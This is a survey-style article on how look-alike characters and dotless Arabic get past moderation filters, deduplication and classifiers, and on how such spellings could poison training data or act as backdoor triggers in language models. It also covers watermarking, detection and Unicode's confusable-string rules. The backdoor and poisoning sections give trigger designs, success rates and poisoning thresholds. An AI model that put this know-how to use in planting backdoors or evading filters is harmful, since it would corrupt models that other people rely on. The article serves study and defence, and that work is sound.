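Websites filter what their users post, and developers filter the text that goes into a training corpus. A website's moderation filter checks short messages one at a time. Users can see when it blocks a message, so they can try another spelling. A corpus filter processes millions or billions of documents, often years after people wrote them, and the writers rarely find out whether their text got through. If an altered post gets past a website's filter and stays online, a crawler can copy it into a corpus.

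### Word lists

The simplest filters search a text for words on a list. They compare code points, so one Cyrillic а in an English insult prevents a match. Encoding variants can also prevent a match by accident. For example, a list of Persian words typed on an Arabic keyboard may not match the same words typed on a Persian keyboard.

Adding altered spellings to a filter's word list helps only with the ones somebody has already found. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found 2,433 altered spellings of 982 words in 1,000 posts from the Offensive Tweets with Homoglyphs dataset. Of these spellings, 172 consisted entirely of look-alike characters.

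Users also make changes that readers can see. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined how users of the online game platform adapt their language to its chat filter. The paper's examples of profanity include "bi$hs". A dollar sign breaks a string comparison as well as a perfect look-alike does, even though it only roughly resembles an s.

Corpus developers also use word lists. For C4, a large corpus of English web pages, they discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. A page would have passed this filter if its only obscenities had altered spellings that were not on the list.

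Text recognition errors can instead cause filters to remove harmless text. If OCR software reads the long s (ſ) in an old book as f, "ſuck" becomes an obscenity, and a word-list filter may discard a page about feeding infants.

### Duplicate removal

Developers remove repeated text from a corpus partly because models memorise it. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which models reproduced a sequence about 1,000 times as often if it occurred ten times in the training data instead of once.

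A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short numbers calculated from every character in a document. Identical documents have the same hash, but changing one code point almost always changes the hash, so the program treats an altered copy as a new document.

Methods for finding near-duplicates tolerate small changes. Many cut each text into overlapping runs of characters or words and calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. For example, a text of 1,000 characters has 992 runs of nine characters. Changing one character in the middle affects nine of them, so if no run repeats, the similarity is 983/1,001, or 98%. With 20 changes far apart, it falls to 812/1,172, or 69%, although 98% of the characters are the same. Whether the program treats the texts as duplicates depends on its similarity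 threshold.

Some programs normalise the text before comparing it. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes how 983,003 scanned library books were prepared for uses such as training language models. To find repeated pages within a book, the program makes a temporary copy of the text in NFKC with standard spaces and quotation marks. It then turns each page into a 128-bit number, so that similar pages get similar numbers, and counts two pages as duplicates if their numbers differ in at most six bits.

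The temporary copy makes the two encodings of é match, but not a Cyrillic а and a Latin a. The published text still keeps details such as curly quotation marks.

Accidental differences already cause filters to miss many duplicates. Silcock and colleagues collected 27,210 articles from American newspapers of 1920 to 1977, many of which had printed the same agency reports. In the test data, 19% of the pairs that people identified as duplicates shared no run of ten words, often because of small OCR errors. Editors had also shortened some of the articles.

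The study scored each method on how well it grouped the duplicates, with 100 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. A common hashing method scored 73.7, while two neural networks trained to recognise duplicates scored 91.5 and 93.7. The networks were much better with OCR errors, but they process tokens, so these scores don't show how well they would handle letters from another script.

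Developers also compare training data with test questions to check that a model hasn't already seen the answers. GPT-3's developers looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both. Replacing one letter with a look-alike prevents a match on every sequence that contains the altered word, so a short test question could stay in the training data.

### Language identification and quality scores

A language identification program compares the character sequences in a text with those typical of each language. A single Cyrillic letter on a long English page changes very few sequences and will rarely affect the result. Substitution matters more in a short post or when the writer has replaced many letters, as in Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos's tests of fastText.

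A corpus filter that misidentifies a page's language may discard the page or put it with texts in another language. A website that makes the same mistake with a post may send it to the wrong moderation model. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that a single model for all languages avoids this problem, because the language doesn't have to be identified first.

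Quality filters often measure how predictable a text is. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small language model to calculate the bits per byte of each paragraph, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly. Look-alike letters in an English word should raise this figure because they rarely occur there. The researchers publish the scores and let users decide what to remove.

Look-alike spellings help a text past only some filters. Word lists and toxicity classifiers remove text when they detect something bad, and an altered spelling can prevent that. A filter that keeps only predictable English, however, is more likely to discard a text the more unusual its characters are. But a few altered words in a long document may be enough to avoid a word list without much effect on the document's average quality score.

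### Classifiers and the "Bad Characters" study

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled comments which tokens and combinations of tokens tend to occur in toxic ones, so it doesn't need a list of insults. Replacing a letter in an insult with a look-alike turns the word's usual token into rarer ones that the classifier has seldom or never seen in an insult. Some older models replace every token outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, which loses the spelling completely.

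Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, carried out the founding study of this weakness. They examined four kinds of change that leave the displayed text looking the same or almost the same:

| Change | What the stored text contains | Effect on IBM's toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | extra characters that have no glyph | none |
| Homoglyphs | look-alikes instead of the ordinary letters | large |
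| Reorderings | letters in another order, with control characters that make them display normally | large |
| Deletions | extra letters, with control characters that remove them from the display | large |

The researchers tested five open-source models, published by Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and three commercial systems: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. The tasks were translating text, detecting toxic comments, finding names, identifying emotions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

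One change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three made most models practically useless. In a test on 250 toxic sentences with up to five changes each, the performance of IBM's classifier fell by as much as 75%.

They could also make some models give a particular wrong answer. With five changes, the model that compares sentences gave the answer they wanted in up to 80.0% of attempts. Without any changes, the figure would be about 33%, since one of the three possible answers is correct. The success rate reached 90.2% for the model that finds names.

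These results are for a determined attacker, since the researchers tried many versions of each change and kept the most damaging one. A look-alike typed by accident will usually do less harm. Some samples were also small, with 50 sentences for Perspective and 20 for each commercial translator.

Sentences altered to confuse Google Translate also made Microsoft's translations worse, and vice versa, so the weakness wasn't specific to one company's system. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open-source models, probably because their tokenizers discard them. This suggests simple text preparation can make a large difference.

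Search engines have the same problem. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, showed that unusual encodings could manipulate the results of Google and Bing. *Bad Characters* gives the example of a dishonest company that hides bad news in its financial reports from the specialist search engines that analysts use. A developer who searches a corpus for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also miss a copy with a Cyrillic letter in it.

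Detectors of AI-written text can fail in the same way. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that one detector's success rate fell from 100% to 59% when look-alikes replaced 20% of the characters. That detector is based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and all the texts were in English, so the result may not apply to newer detectors or other languages.

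### What newer filters changed

In December 2021, Perspective introduced a model that works directly on bytes and has no fixed list of tokens, so it never replaces part of a word with an "unknown" marker. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, used it for ten new languages, including Arabic, but at first kept the existing models for languages such as English.

Lees and colleagues tested the byte-based model and three others on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with other characters that people could still read. They measured how often each model gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The byte-based model did best at every level of alteration, but all four got worse as more letters were replaced.

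Training on altered text helped more. After training on comments with 30% of the letters changed, the byte-based model scored 86.0% on such text, as high as it had on ordinary comments. A model with a fixed token list reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its original score. Many of the replacements were visible, such as a digit for a letter, so the test covered more than look-alikes.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a separate tool now that AI has improved.

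Large language models can also filter text, but altered spellings affect them too. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as moderators of Chinese posts. The researchers split characters into their parts, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, or replaced parts with look-alikes from other scripts. People could still identify 99% of the altered characters without context.

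The researchers gave each model the original and altered versions of the same posts, 176,916 pairs in total. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. False alarms also rose, by 4.7 points, so the models didn't simply become more lenient.

The effect depended on which words were changed. The table shows results for posts with changes only in the words that mattered most for the decision (such as an insult or the name of a group), only in the other words, or in both.

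| Altered words | Drop in accuracy | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Important words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Other words only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Even when the important words were intact, the models reversed almost a fifth of their correct decisions. Accuracy fell much less because other decisions changed from wrong to right. Many of the posts were probably borderline, so a small change could change the decision either way. The human annotators often disagreed about them before settling on a final label.

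Warning the models about altered characters barely helped. When look-alikes from other scripts replaced parts of characters, the warning raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the posts as images helped somewhat with these look-alikes but made split characters harder to handle.

These losses are far smaller than those in *Bad Characters*, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues altered posts according to fixed rules, whereas Boucher and colleagues looked for the changes that did the most damage to each model.

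### Arabic without its dots

According to Rom and Bar, some Arabic speakers use special keyboards and apps to leave the letter dots out of their social media posts and avoid automatic moderation. Most native speakers still seem to understand the posts.

Removing the dot from the Arabic letter خ produces the ordinary letter ح, but other letters, such as beh (ب), have no modern dotless counterpart, so writers need a special character that Unicode encodes for old texts. A filter may therefore receive either a different valid word or an unfamiliar string.

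To measure the effect, Rom and Bar trained CAMeLBERT, an Arabic language model, for two tasks: classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then removed the dots from the test texts and tried three remedies.

The scores in the table are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of what it should and raises few false alarms. The maximum is 100.

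| Test text | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| With dots | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Without dots | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Without dots, and dots removed from the token list | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Without dots, and dotless versions added to the token list | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Dots restored by another model | 68.27 | 67.97 |

The scores fell mainly because the tokenizer didn't recognise the dotless letters and replaced the words with "unknown" markers. Scores for identifying names fell most, because a model can predict the mood of a tweet from a few remaining words but has to identify each name separately.

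The two changes to the token list needed no further training. Removing the dots from the list made 5,852 of its 30,000 entries identical to others, so the model could no longer distinguish some tokens. Adding dotless versions with the same numbers as the original tokens avoided this problem, and the model handled ordinary text as before.

For the last remedy, Rom and Bar trained a translation model on ten million tweets to turn dotless Arabic back into ordinary Arabic. It worked best for sentiment but worst for names, presumably because it sometimes produced a wrong word, which does more harm when that word is a name.

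The missing dots caused so many unknown words only because CAMeLBERT was trained on text with dots. When Alomari and colleagues built models from dotless Wikipedia text, slightly fewer test words were unknown than with dotted text.

Rom and Bar didn't test how well models detect offensive posts, so their scores don't show how many would get past a filter. But moderation systems often use the same type of model, and one that fails to recognise most words can hardly detect offensive posts.

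Newer Arabic filters may work differently. Perspective's byte-based model can represent every dotless letter, but Lees and colleagues tested altered spellings only in English. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a moderation filter for Arabic language models that takes account of religious and cultural expectations. Applying those expectations requires more than a list of forbidden words, but it still depends on recognising the words.

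### Look-alikes in real offensive posts

The tweets Cooper and colleagues studied show that people used look-alike letters in offensive posts long before researchers tested them systematically. New look-alikes, most of them Cyrillic, appeared in the dataset every year from 2009 to 2022. The dataset contains only tweets with such letters, so it can't show how common they are on Twitter overall.

Cooper and colleagues tested four hate speech detectors on 700 of the tweets, first as posted and then after people had restored the normal letters. They also trained the detectors on some of the altered tweets and tested them on the rest. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

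| Detector | Normal letters | As posted | As posted, after training on altered tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

Detector 4 found 78% of the hateful tweets when they were written with normal letters, but only 16% of them as posted. The other three detectors also missed many more of the tweets as posted, although their detection rates fell less.

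Training improved all four detectors, partly because they learned the look-alikes and partly because they learned what the dataset's labellers counted as hate speech. When the researchers trained and tested the detectors on tweets with normal letters, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.94. For detectors 2 to 4, the gap between scores on normal and altered tweets fell from 0.22–0.43 before training to 0.05–0.07 after. Detector 1 still had a gap of 0.21, so training on altered tweets doesn't work equally well for every model.

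## How look-alike spellings could be used to poison training data

Someone who disguises an insult to get it past a website's filter has succeeded once other people read it. Altered text can poison a language model only if it gets into a corpus, survives the developer's cleaning and appears often enough for the model to learn from it. What the model has to learn depends on whether the attacker wants to plant a hidden trigger, teach a false association or make the model worse at a whole language.

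### From a web page to a corpus

Recent studies of poisoning usually assume that attackers can publish text on the web but can't see or change the developer's systems. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a corpus. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 Common Crawl pages. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus.

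Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that contained them, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. Counting pages without comments as failures, the overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 0.13%. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The true chance could be lower, because some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and it could differ for developers who use other filters. The figure is also a poor guide to a Persian corpus, because the English check presumably removed most pages in other languages.

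The planted comments were ordinary English. Unusual characters are more likely to be filtered out, though cleaning removes fewer of them than one might expect. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes marks made of invisible characters, which writers can hide in their texts to find out later whether somebody trained a model on them. The researchers recreated several typical cleaning procedures, and the marks survived unless they used one of seven characters that the procedure for the Pile, an older corpus, deletes. Some quality filters may still give such texts a low score and discard them.

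Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A rewriting model would probably also replace a stray Cyrillic letter with its Latin look-alike, but it might keep a wrong word that fits the sentence.

### A hidden trigger

A backdoor trigger is an input pattern that makes a poisoned model behave as the attacker chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned training examples, a short, odd phrase comes before the question, and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model accepts any wrong suggestion that follows the phrase but otherwise behaves normally. A tester would have to guess the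 phrase to find the backdoor.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy measures how well the model performs without the trigger, and a well-hidden backdoor leaves it unchanged. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measured how often a model ignored strings that resembled the trigger. This third measure matters for look-alike triggers because the ordinary spelling looks just like the trigger. If the model also reacted to the ordinary spelling, users would set off the backdoor by accident and probably notice it.

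In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) used look-alike letters as triggers in three kinds of system. They replaced a few letters in some of the training texts and changed the target outputs for those texts. After training, the look-alike letters caused a toxicity classifier to accept toxic comments, a translation model to add a French sentence that sent readers to a website, and a question-answering model to reply with a proverb about apples.

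| Task | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 87 | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| Translating English into French | about 20,400 | 0.05% | nearly 100% |
| Answering questions | 27 | 0.03% | over 90% |

The number of poisoned examples for translation is high because the training data contained 40.8 million sentence pairs. Li and colleagues didn't test a lower poisoning rate for translation, so fewer examples might have been enough. None of the three models became noticeably worse at its normal task.

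Triggers with more look-alikes were more reliable. With 3% of the comments poisoned, replacing one letter at the start of a comment worked 83.7% of the time, and replacing three worked 98.7% of the time. For the translation model, the trigger's position also mattered. Three look-alikes worked in 99.8% of sentences when they came at the beginning, as in training, but in only 5.7% when they came at the end.

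The toxicity test is less realistic than it seems. Li and colleagues imagined an attacker who posts altered text on websites and waits for developers to collect it, but in the experiment they themselves labelled the poisoned comments as harmless. In practice, the developer's annotators would usually choose the labels, and the insults would look unchanged to them. An attacker has more control over translation data, because someone who publishes a page in two languages writes both the input and the output.

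A rare character makes a good trigger because ordinary training text rarely contains examples that contradict the association between that character and the attacker's chosen label. The toxicity classifier's tokenizer replaced every word containing look-alikes with the same "unknown" marker, so the classifier only had to learn to associate that marker with "harmless". Many newer tokenizers have no such marker and produce an unusual sequence of tokens instead, so the 2021 success rates may not apply to models that use them.

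The same rarity makes the trigger easy to find. A program can list every word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a person could read 87 suspicious comments in an hour. Li and colleagues concede that a spell check would catch their look-alikes, although it would take time and might delete legitimate symbols from formulas. For systems with such a check, they developed another trigger made of fluent, machine-written sentences.

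Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, planted a look-alike trigger in CLIP, the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. When a prompt about boats on a lake contained a Cyrillic o, the generator produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. They trained a copy of the encoder to give ordinary prompts roughly the same embeddings as the original encoder did, and to give prompts with the Cyrillic letter the embedding of a description chosen by the attacker.

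By default, each training step used 128 ordinary prompts and 32 altered ones per backdoor, so with one backdoor a fifth of the examples were poisoned. Struppek and colleagues measured similarity instead of an attack success rate, because a picture can match a description more or less closely. The pictures still matched the attacker's descriptions reliably when one encoder contained 32 backdoors. Planting a single backdoor took less than two minutes.

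This attacker needs much more control than someone who posts comments, because he has to train the encoder himself and then get other people to download it, for example from a misleading web address. The experiment shows how precisely a model can respond to one letter, but not how easily someone could train it to do so by poisoning a web corpus. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) also suggests a "Hi" in Cyrillic letters as a trigger, but its attacker changes the model's embeddings directly.

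In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appeared in its input. One trigger was a row of rare Unicode full stops, and the other was a company's name in a file path, which would be normal on that company's computers.

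The table shows how often the most effective kind of poison worked. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Rare characters | Ordinary file paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The rare full stops worked much less well as a trigger than the file path, but perhaps not because they were rare. They appeared in background text unrelated to the user's task, while the file path was part of the request. They also didn't replace letters inside a word, so the experiment doesn't directly test look-alike spellings. Still, the file path contained no unusual characters, so a developer who removed every suspicious character from the corpus would have left that trigger in place.

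### A false association

An attacker could also try to use real-word errors to teach a model something false that it repeats to everyone, with no trigger needed. If many documents had رویشی ("vegetative") where روبشی ("scanning") belongs, a model might learn the wrong term, and each document would look like it contained an ordinary typo.

The accidental case of "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a model can learn a meaningless technical phrase from the web. But the tests used only passages from the scanned articles, and nobody knows how many copies of the phrase were in the models' training data.

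Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger preceded random gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

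The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the kind of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes backdoors planted in models after their main training. Mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones taught Qwen3-8B to answer "Michael" in German, but 400 didn't. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone didn't work at all, so some clean data helped the attack. Adding more clean examples eventually weakened the backdoor when there were 500 poisoned ones, but with 1,500 poisoned examples the backdoor still worked alongside 400,000 clean ones.

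Even where 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, they may not be enough to create a false association. Ordinary text doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger, so training on it doesn't counteract the backdoor. But it does contain the correct form of a technical term. If w documents use the wrong term and c use the correct one, the wrong term's share is w/(w + c). A set of 250 wrong documents therefore has a share of 0.1% for a common term with 250,000 correct documents, but 71% for a rare term with 100. A model that reproduced these frequencies would nearly always get the common term right and usually get the rare one wrong.

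Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, studied invented facts that nothing else in the training data contradicts. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie and added documents that described it as Argentine. A model with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, clearly preferred "Argentina" to other countries once there were 256 such documents. Each document was worded differently, and a set of 25 passed the duplicate filters they tried. The effect weakened when they increased the rest of the training data without enlarging the model.

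Graf and colleagues tried to change a model's preference between two real companies, such as Citroën and Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 52.5% of comparisons without poisoning and in 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. The poisoned tokens numbered about 520,000, slightly more than in the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. After clean training to follow instructions, however, the poisoned model favoured the attacker's choice by only 2.3 percentage points more than the clean one.

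In these tests, larger models lost more of the planted preference during later training, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors were stronger in larger models. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different behaviours and different measures. Later training can also easily change a slight preference for one carmaker without anyone trying to, while a response to a specific trigger may never come up during that training.

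None of these experiments tested whether a one-dot swap could plant a false association. Even if it could, its use would be limited, because few pairs of words differ by only a dot and also produce a false statement useful to the attacker when swapped. The planted claims about Heritage Pie and Citroën were in plain words, which can express anything. The main advantage of a spelling error is that it looks innocent if somebody finds it.

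In the poisoning studies by Souly, Graf and Hu and their colleagues, the researchers experimented on models they had trained for the purpose. The studies don't describe a case in which someone used near-identical spellings to poison a model that other people were using.

### Making a model worse at a small language

For an attacker who wants to cause general damage rather than teach the model something specific, the share of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents. For example, 10,000 altered pages are 0.001% of a corpus of a billion pages but 10% of a corpus of 100,000. Graf and colleagues therefore consider models for languages with little text on the web especially vulnerable, although they didn't test this.

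*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share of its training data increases. It compares the model's perplexity with that of an otherwise identical model trained only on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity is roughly C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants.

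The exponent a determines how much harm small amounts of poison do. If a is 2, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the harm, but if it is 0.5, a tenth of the poison still does almost a third. In a simple theory, a should be 2, because poison shifts a trained model away from its best state by a distance proportional to ε, and near that state the error grows with the square of the distance. But the exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The researchers think this may be because rare examples carry much of what a model has to learn.

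Their experiments didn't involve small languages or look-alike spellings. Encoding variants probably do much less damage than the same amount of nonsense text, because the words are still there and a model can learn a second spelling. In Doctor and colleagues' tests, for example, merging the many accidental variants in the Sindhi Wikipedia reduced prediction error by only 1.3%. Those variants mostly followed regular habits, though, and replacing letters at random would make words harder to learn.

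*LexiMark* (2025) reports that a model's performance dropped significantly after further training on text with look-alike letters. The paper proposes a competing way of marking text, so showing the weaknesses of this one helped its case. In many corpora, heavy substitution would fail as poisoning because a language identification program would sort the pages under another language or discard them. The small language would then lose text instead of gaining bad text, though that loss could also hurt a model.

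An attacker can do the same kind of damage without look-alikes by adding false or meaningless text to the sources that training data in small languages depends on. Wikipedia is among the largest sources of text in many of these languages, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that somebody could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

### Look-alikes as watermarks

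Some authors have a legitimate reason to put look-alikes into training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) propose using them as a hidden mark that lets authors test whether somebody has trained a model on their documents. The method also provides evidence of what a model learns from look-alikes deliberately added to a corpus.

The researchers chose 28 replacements that look identical to the original letters in two common fonts. Before publishing, an author picks a secret random pattern that determines which letters to replace. In the simpler version, the pattern is 28 yes-or-no choices that apply to every document. In the other version, each word has its own choices, so "have" might get a Cyrillic letter while "dream" keeps its ordinary letters.

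To test a model, the author applies many other random patterns to the same documents and measures the model's loss, or average prediction error, on each version. A model that never saw the marked documents would predict the secret version better than the others only by chance. If the tested model predicts only 10 of 1,000 random versions better than the secret one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1%. The author can limit false accusations by deciding in advance how small this probability has to be.

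Wei and colleagues measure the strength of a mark with a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the secret version and the average loss on the random ones. If the random versions have an average loss of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the secret version has a loss of 5.2, then Z = (5.2 − 6.0)/0.2 = −4, which is very strong evidence. A score of −2 corresponds to a probability of roughly 5%.

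Repetition makes a mark stronger, but only up to a point. The researchers also tested marks made of a random string at the end of each document, and found little gain beyond 200 documents. They then looked for hashes that occurred naturally in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect hashes that appeared at least 90 times, and a few of the longest after only 12 appearances. Some frequent hashes left a weak trace because most of the copies were in a single document.

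Choosing the letters separately for each word worked better than using one pattern throughout, because it allowed far more possible patterns. Look-alike marks became weaker when several authors used them independently. Most words have only a few altered spellings, so with enough authors, nearly all of them appear in the training data and the secret ones no longer stand out. An attacker using a look-alike spelling as a trigger could have the same problem if many other people had already put that spelling on the web.

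These experiments show that models can learn altered spellings from a few hundred documents. But the test detects a small difference in prediction error, which may not affect what the model writes. A poisoner needs to change the model's behaviour, so a detectable mark is much weaker evidence that poisoning is feasible than a working backdoor would be.

Cleaning can remove the mark completely, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. *LexiMark* points out that a developer only has to replace the look-alikes with standard letters. Cui and colleagues removed all non-English characters from their data as a routine step before testing duplicate filters, which would also have destroyed look-alike marks. Replacing look-alikes would also disable a trigger made from them, but it would leave رویشی in a Persian text because all of its letters are ordinary Persian letters.

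### Telling accident from intent

Readers can rarely tell from a single altered word why somebody wrote it. Even a deliberate look-alike isn't necessarily meant to poison training data. *Data interference* (2025) mentions look-alikes in fake web addresses and in hidden messages on social media. People also use them to avoid moderation or to mark their documents.

Patterns across a document can be more informative than a single odd spelling. Somebody who types Persian on an Arabic keyboard will normally produce the Arabic yeh and kaf throughout the text. A single Cyrillic letter in an English word is harder to explain this way, since the writer would have had to switch keyboards mid-word. OCR software that confuses ب and ی will probably do so in several words on a page, and anyone with the page image can check. A wrong dot that affects only one technical term, in hundreds of otherwise clean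 documents, would be more suspicious. But copying can spread a single error, as it probably did with "vegetative electron microscopy", so an investigator has to check whether the documents share other text.

The timing of edits can also help detect poisoning. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. If many accounts add the same unusual spelling to unrelated pages within a few days, a shared typing habit is an unlikely explanation.

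If attacks are rare, searching for even a good sign of intent will turn up mostly innocent pages. Suppose an attacker wrote 100 of a million pages, and a certain pattern appears on all 100 and, by accident, on 1% of the others. A search for the pattern will find the 100 poisoned pages and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the results are poisoned. If a second, unrelated sign also appears on all the attacker's pages and on 1% of the others, a search for pages with both signs will find the 100 poisoned pages and only about 100 innocent ones.

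Developers don't always need to know the motive behind a look-alike spelling. Replacing a Cyrillic а in an English word with a Latin a is equally safe whether the writer was careless or malicious. The motive matters more once they have found a poisoned document, because an attacker has probably written others, which may contain no unusual spellings.

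## How Unicode and domain-name rules detect confusable strings

A program needs a list of look-alike letters before it can replace them. The Unicode Consortium publishes such a list and a method for comparing strings with it, and ICANN has its own rules for domain names. Both organisations designed their rules for identifiers, such as domain names, user names and function names in program code. An identifier must stand for only one thing, so the rules can be strict. Someone who can't register a name because it resembles another can usually pick a different one, but an author who needs the word "scanning" in an article doesn't have that option.

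### The skeleton test

The Unicode Consortium's method turns each string into an internal form, its skeleton. If two skeletons are identical, the strings count as confusable. For text that runs from left to right, there are four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their marks. Russian й becomes и plus a code point for the curved mark, so both ways of storing the letter now agree.
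2. Remove characters that normally have no visible shape of their own, such as the zero width non-joiner.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, which stands for a whole group of look-alikes. Cyrillic а becomes Latin a, the digit 1 becomes l, and œ becomes the two letters o and e. A character without an entry in the table stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the replacements may have brought in new marks.

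The prototypes are in a file named confusables.txt, part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026), which belongs to version 18.0.0 of the security standard. Here is the calculation for "paypal" and a twin with two Cyrillic letters:

| Stage | paypal | pаypаl, with Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Stored string | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0430 0079 0070 0430 006C |
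| After steps 1 and 2 | no change | no change |
| After step 3 | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C | 0070 0061 0079 0070 0061 006C |
| After step 4 | no change | no change |

The skeletons match. "Paypa1", which ends in the digit 1, would also match if its first letter were lowercase. An invisible non-joiner in the middle of "paypal" would not prevent a match.

The prototype of m is the pair rn, so "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern". That makes them confusable, although they are different words and both are spelled correctly. The test checks only whether a reader might mistake one string for the other, so it treats this pair exactly like the two versions of "paypal".

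The second step has a similar effect in Persian. نامهای ("names of") and نامه‌ای ("a letter") differ only by a non-joiner, so they have the same skeleton. Some languages need the non-joiner, so the Unicode Consortium doesn't want a blanket ban on it. Its default profile for identifiers has excluded the non-joiner since version 15.0, but a system that has to accept naturally written Persian names can allow it between letters that would otherwise connect.

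Skeletons can also change when the Unicode Consortium revises its table. A website that stores the skeletons of its user names must recalculate them after an update, or it will compare new skeletons with old ones.

### Right-to-left text

Computers store Arabic and Hebrew letters in reading order, and display software arranges them from right to left. Numbers inside such text still run from left to right. Two strings that store the same characters in different orders can therefore look the same on screen, and the four steps alone would not detect this.

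The full method first puts the code points in the order they appear on screen. It then moves any marks back behind their letters and swaps characters that the display mirrors, such as < and >. The Unicode Consortium illustrates this with two short strings that mix Latin or Greek letters with Hebrew letters, a digit and a bracket. The table shows them on a left-to-right line.

| Stage | First string | Second string |
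|---|---|---|
| As stored | Latin A, 1, <, shin, dot | Greek Α, shin, dot, >, 1 |
| In display order | Latin A, 1, <, dot, shin | Greek Α, 1, >, dot, shin |
| Marks behind their letters | Latin A, 1, <, shin, dot | Greek Α, 1, >, shin, dot |
| Brackets mirrored | Latin A, 1, <, shin, dot | Greek Α, 1, <, shin, dot |
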